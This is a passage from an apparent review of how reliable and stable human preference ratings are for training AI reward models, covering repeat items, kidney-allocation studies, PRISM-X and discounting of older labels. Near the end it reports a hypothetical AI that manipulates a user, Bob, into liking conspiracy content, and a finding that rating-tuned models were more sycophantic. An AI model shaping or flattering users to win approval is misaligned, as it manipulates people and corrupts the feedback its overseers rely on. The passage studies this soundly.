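where p₀ is the probability without the change. Suppose 20% of votes come from exhausted raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to favour a comforting answer. A pair that should be tied then comes out at 53%, and the gap in the reward model rises by about 0.12. Collecting a million more votes under the same conditions would only measure the wrong value more precisely.

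Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative, because they make raters' answers correlated. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Their votes are then about as precise as those of 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under sustained strain will increasingly favour answers that offer immediate emotional support. They rely mainly on reports about content moderators, who often view violent or abusive material under heavy workloads, and have no direct evidence from people who compare AI outputs. A company could test the prediction by checking whether a rater's choices change with recent exposure to distressing prompts, after accounting for the topic and the models. Outsiders usually can't, because public datasets rarely record what raters saw earlier or how long they had been working.

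### Building checks into a dataset

The most direct way to measure how often raters contradict themselves is to show them some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The repeats should be a random sample, because if a program picks hard pairs, raters will look less consistent than they are on ordinary ones.

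The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even 20 give only a rough estimate of one rater's consistency. A rater whose true repeat agreement is 80% could easily score from 60% to 95%, and about a quarter of raters who answer at random would score 60% or more. Twenty repeats from each of 100 raters would measure their average agreement to within about two percentage points, which is enough to estimate the limit on a model's accuracy.

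Swapping the order of the two outputs in half of the repeats tests for position effects. If raters match their earlier choice 80% of the time in the original order but only 60% of the time after a swap, position is affecting some of their answers. An analyst who swapped every repeat couldn't separate this effect from ordinary noise.

Pairs of identical outputs show whether raters are paying attention, since nobody should call one of them much better. Qiu and colleagues included identical pairs in their similarity study, and raters gave them the maximum score of 5 in 46 of 48 ratings and a 4 in the other two. If raters have to choose a winner, identical pairs can instead reveal a preference for the left or right side. "Golden questions", which have a known answer, also test attention. A rater who answers these correctly but often contradicts themselves on other pairs probably has weak preferences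 rather than poor concentration.

A tie option lets people with weak preferences avoid guessing. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate for pairs of models on Chatbot Arena was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for closely matched models. Analysts shouldn't simply discard ties, because doing so makes any gap between the models look larger. If A wins 45 votes, B wins 35 and 20 are ties, A's win rate is 56% without the ties and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. This difference grows with the number of ties.

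Repeats can still miss a gradual change in standards. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled examples of a rhetorical habit in research papers, including whether each was annoying. One kept the same label for 61 of 80 hidden repeats, and the other for 67. But the share of recent examples that the more consistent rater found annoying rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. Analysts should also record when raters gave each answer and track the overall rates.

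Raters who see the same pair again after a few minutes may remember their answer, while after a long gap, such as the two years before PRISM-X, their tastes may have changed. Asking the same person after both a short and a long delay helps separate noise from changes in taste. If Ann contradicts herself on 20% of pairs after three days and 35% after a year, noise alone could explain the 20%, but probably not the 15-point increase.

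## Whether preferences last over days and years

Ann's extra contradictions after a year suggest that some of her preferences have changed, and with a few assumptions we can estimate how many. When her preference stays the same, she gives the same answer twice 80% of the time. For a pair where it has reversed, her two answers should match only 20% of the time. If a share c of her preferences have reversed, then

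repeat agreement after a year = (1 − c) × 80% + c × 20%

Ann agrees with herself on 65% of pairs after a year, so c is 25%. This estimate assumes that all pairs are equally noisy. If most of her reversals were on close calls, where her answers match little more than half the time anyway, the true value of c would be higher.

A single session can't provide this estimate, because repeats a few minutes apart leave almost no time for a preference to change. One later repeat isn't enough either, since a contradiction looks the same whether the rater wavered or changed their mind. We can learn more from the order of several answers. Suppose Ben and Dana each compare the two answers about leftover rice once per session for ten sessions, and both pick the short one five times. Ben picks it in the first five sessions and never again, while Dana goes back and forth. Ben has probably changed his mind,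 because the same ten choices in random order would show a single switch only once in 126 cases. Dana probably finds the answers about equally good. A developer might want to follow Ben's new preference but average Dana's answers.

### Choices between kidney patients

The most detailed evidence from repeated sessions concerns moral choices, not judgements of AI outputs. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to up to ten 60-question sessions over two weeks. The analysis covers the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 questions.

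The same six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their features shuffled. In the larger study, the patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Three comparisons were uncontroversial, meaning that nearly everyone chose the same patient, and on these participants departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time. On controversial comparisons, the researchers reported that participants did so around 10–18% of the time. The averages for the three controversial comparisons in the larger study were between 12% and 14%, and only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six comparisons.

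These percentages measure how often people depart from their usual choice, so they can't be compared directly with the 32% of preferences that people failed to repeat in the three-day test of AI outputs. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time would give the same answer twice about 76% of the time. That is still higher than the 68% in the three-day test, but the tasks are too different to say why.

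Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people sometimes departed from their usual choice. In the larger study, people saw a window where they could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. In the controversial comparisons, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds against 6. They were less consistent when the weights fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

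*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each patient now had eight features, and participants saw each of the six repeated comparisons twice per session. The comparisons ranged from the easiest, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where four features favoured each patient.

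Participants departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were harder. People who relied on more features were also less consistent.

These rates may not apply to chatbots. The kidney patients were described in short lists of labelled facts, while a rater has to work out from the text whether an answer is accurate or evasive, which could make judgements of AI outputs noisier. But people may agonise more over who gets a kidney than over which answer about rice is better, which could have the opposite effect.

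### Measuring answers and decision rules

Keswani and colleagues use two measures. Response stability describes a person's answers to one repeated comparison:

response stability = times the person made their more frequent choice / times they saw the comparison

This score runs from 50% to 100%, and the 6–20% above is what remains when it is subtracted from 100%. It ignores the order of the answers, so Ben and Dana would both score 50%, although only Ben seems to have changed his mind. It is also too high for people who gave few answers. A participant with three sessions gave six answers, and someone who chose all six by tossing a coin would average 66%, because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck.

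Model stability compares the rules that seem to underlie a person's answers in different sessions. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each person's answers in each session, then used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the agreement between these predictions, corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa. If two models agree on 85% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7.

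A low score may not mean that the person changed, since 60 answers can't determine a rule exactly. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues invented a perfectly consistent decision-maker who always chose the patient who had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependants, and so on through the features. They fitted models to this decision-maker's answers to the questions that participants had seen. In the larger study, models from different sessions agreed on 89% of all possible comparisons for the invented decision-maker and 83% for real participants. So more than half of the apparent change in real people's rules could come from having too few answers. The exact share depends on the invented rule, because some rules are harder for a regression to recover.

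Keswani and colleagues also found that model stability fell as the time between sessions grew. This decline is better evidence of real change than the overall level of stability, because the shortage of answers affects sessions one day apart as much as sessions ten days apart. But the correlation was only −0.12, so time explained very little of the variation.

### Simpler rules or random variation

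To see how people's rules changed, the researchers split participants at the median of each measure. They also measured how complex each person's rule was, using the entropy of the importance given to each feature. The entropy is zero if a single feature decides every choice and about 2.1 if all eight matter equally.

| Answers | Fitted rules | People | How the rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Started fairly simple and became simpler |
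| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Started more complex and became simpler |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Stayed complex, with little change |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Stayed complex, with large shifts in the weights |

People with steadier answers tended to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired and looking for a shortcut, and their choices would be the same either way.

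The 153 people in the last row are even harder to interpret. Their fitted feature weights seemed to change a great deal, but random answers would also have that effect. Keswani and colleagues report that the total shift in this group's weights grew strongly over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74), but they calculated the total by adding up squared changes, so it can only go up. These participants also answered faster than the 55 people whose answers varied but whose rules held steady, which suggests that some were deliberating less.

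Inconsistency made people's choices harder to predict. The researchers trained neural networks on each participant's choices and fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on everyone's choices together. With one type of individual model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent, and with GPT-2 it was 5 points higher. Some of this gap is unavoidable because no model can predict random variation.

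The researchers also ran a more informative test of change, training a model on one session and testing it on later ones. If answers only fluctuated around a fixed preference, the model's error rate should stay level. For the least steady group, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant in three of four cases and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. Either these participants' preferences were changing or their answers were becoming more random as the study went on.

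### Returning to AI outputs

People may revise their opinion of an AI output for a good reason, such as discovering that it was wrong. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such revisions. Eight people used a browser extension to rate their own conversations with chatbots. When a related email suggested that someone might have acted on the advice, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for new ratings. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

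In 40 cases, participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the response, and in 32 of those they lowered it. In an interview, one participant described telling colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learning that the policy had been repealed. A rating lowered after such a discovery reflects new information rather than noise. Training a model on the first rating would reward it for sounding trustworthy rather than for being correct.

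The numbers are weaker evidence than the story. If most first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, random variation alone would lower more of them than it raised. Trust was also the only one of several qualities with a statistically significant change, and only just (p = 0.045).

For longer periods, the main source is PRISM-X, in which Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants after about two years. The share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. Yet when participants were shown the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. When offered the chance to edit it, 46.8% did, mostly in small ways.

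Endorsing an old statement is much weaker evidence of stable preferences than making the same choices in old comparisons would be. Participants could see what they had written, and people like to appear consistent. People can also keep endorsing a general statement after their tastes change a lot. Someone who asked for "clear and honest answers" in 2023 could stand by those words even if they used to pick the long answer about rice and now pick the short one. Showing participants their old pairs of outputs, without their old ratings, would directly test whether their preferences had changed.

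The models in PRISM-X provide indirect evidence. Given one response from each of four models, participants chose the model tuned to their own 2023 ratings 31.8% of the time and the model tuned to everyone's ratings 28.5% of the time. After longer conversations, they rated the personal model only 1.5 points higher than the general one on a 100-point scale. Participants' tastes may have changed too much for the old ratings to help, or they may never have differed much from the average. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no personal model trained on fresh ratings.

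PRISM-X also shows how much people's answers vary within one sitting. After each set of conversations, participants ranked the four models and rated them. The top-ranked model was also the top-rated one in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. So if someone's favourite changes between 2023 and 2025, we can't attribute the change to the passage of time without first checking how often such differences appear within one sitting.

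### Giving old answers less weight

If preferences do change, a model fitted to all the answers equally will describe a mixture of old and new tastes. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, reduce this problem by giving older answers less weight. In Bradley–Terry terms, the program maximises

Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(u_winner − u_loser)

where T is the present, t is the time step when the rater answered, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Answers from the most recent step count in full, those from the step before count γ times as much, and so on. With γ = 0.95, an answer loses half its weight in about 13 or 14 steps. A simpler alternative is a sliding window, which ignores everything before a cutoff.

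Suppose a rater compares a short answer with a long one once a month for 20 months. They pick the short answer 20% of the time in the first ten months and 80% in the last ten, with the exceptions spread evenly. The table shows what we would estimate today. The last column is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision.

| Weighting | Estimated chance of picking the short answer | Effective number of answers |
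|---|---|---|
| All answers equal | 50% | 20 |
| γ = 0.95 | 58% | 18 |
| γ = 0.8 | 74% | 9 |
| Last ten answers only | 80% | 10 |

Forgetting older answers faster brings the estimate closer to the current 80% but bases it on less data. The sliding window does best here because its cutoff happens to fall exactly where the preference changed, which an analyst wouldn't normally know. If the preference had never changed, forgetting would only have discarded useful answers.

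Son and colleagues derive a value for γ that balances these costs:

γ = 1 − √(B / (d·T))

Here d is the number of features, T is the number of time steps, and B is an upper limit on the total distance the true feature weights have moved. With eight features and 100 steps, γ is 0.95 if B = 2 and 0.90 if B = 8. The formula requires us to know B in advance, and the guarantee also requires some data from every time step. The method applies the same rate of forgetting to every rater and every feature, although someone's taste for brevity may change much faster than their dislike of errors.

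The tests used only simulated changes. In one, the researchers gradually shifted survey answers from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for standard training. In others, one reward model labelled the older data and a different one labelled the newer data. Discounting then helped by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and reversed most of the labels, and it did no harm when there was no change. The method can therefore follow a change that researchers build into the data, but these tests don't establish whether real preference datasets change enough for discounting to matter.

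Other methods are designed to forget more selectively. *PEARL* (2026) deals with the case where only some users change, and adapts to its own prediction errors. In a simulation where 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences, it fell behind at first but finished 3.6 points ahead of a method that always took the option it currently rated best. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that a system that gets no feedback after it acts can't detect that a user has switched, so its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to how long it runs. Such feedback limits that growth to the number of switches, but the proof assumes that the user's correction always identifies the right action. A system that treated each of Dana's answers as a reliable correction would keep switching back and forth with her.

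Keswani and colleagues also argue that discounting suits people who have changed their minds, while methods designed for noisy labels suit people whose answers vary at random. Their participants seem to have included both, so any single method would have been wrong for some of them.

### Which preference to follow

Even if we knew exactly how a preference had changed, we would still have to decide whether an AI system should follow the old preference or the new one. Keswani and colleagues argue that this depends on why it changed. If people simplified their rules because they were tired, the system should follow their earlier choices, which took more of the information into account. If they simplified because they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. If someone's answers keep varying, they may not have formed a preference yet and might need more practice.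 They may also be thinking each case through afresh, and the system could then use their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies.

This is sensible but hard to apply, because choices don't reveal the reason for a change. Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask people for their reasons. That should help with cases like the repealed workplace policy, but it may help less with fatigue, since people often explain their judgements by picking a plausible cause.

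A person can also hold two preferences at once, depending on how far ahead they are thinking. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people compared ordinary chatbot responses with those of a model trained to act less like an oracle on personal questions. Under ordinary instructions, they chose the retrained model 46% of the time. People who judged the responses with self-discovery in mind chose it 53% of the time, a small difference but enough to make it the majority choice.

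The problem is harder when the AI system itself causes the change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to chat with either an AI system or another person for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI system said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT also shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. These preferences are about whom to talk to rather than which output is better, but they show that using an AI system can change what people want from it.

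Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse what happens when a system is trained to satisfy preferences that it can influence. In their main example, the system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. After three exposures, the total is +100. The result depends on whose judgement counts:

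| Preferences the system follows | What it does to Bob | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Exposes him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those he has at the end | Exposes him, even if it plans only one step ahead | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
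| All those he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing at all |

The last rule allows an action plan only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no AI system. Following the initial preference also has risks. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him long after he wanted to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful.

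They consider ordinary RLHF closest to following the preferences people have at the end, because raters judge an output after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. PRISM-X provides some support for this concern. Models tuned on PRISM ratings were more sycophantic than the others by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher even after the researchers controlled for length. But five-minute conversations can't show whether the same people would still approve after a year of flattery.

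Carroll and colleagues point out that influence most of us would welcome can produce the same scores. Bob's could be identical if the system had coaxed him into a form of exercise that he hated at first and came to love. People also use tutors and therapists partly in order to change, so Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that AI systems should avoid all influence.
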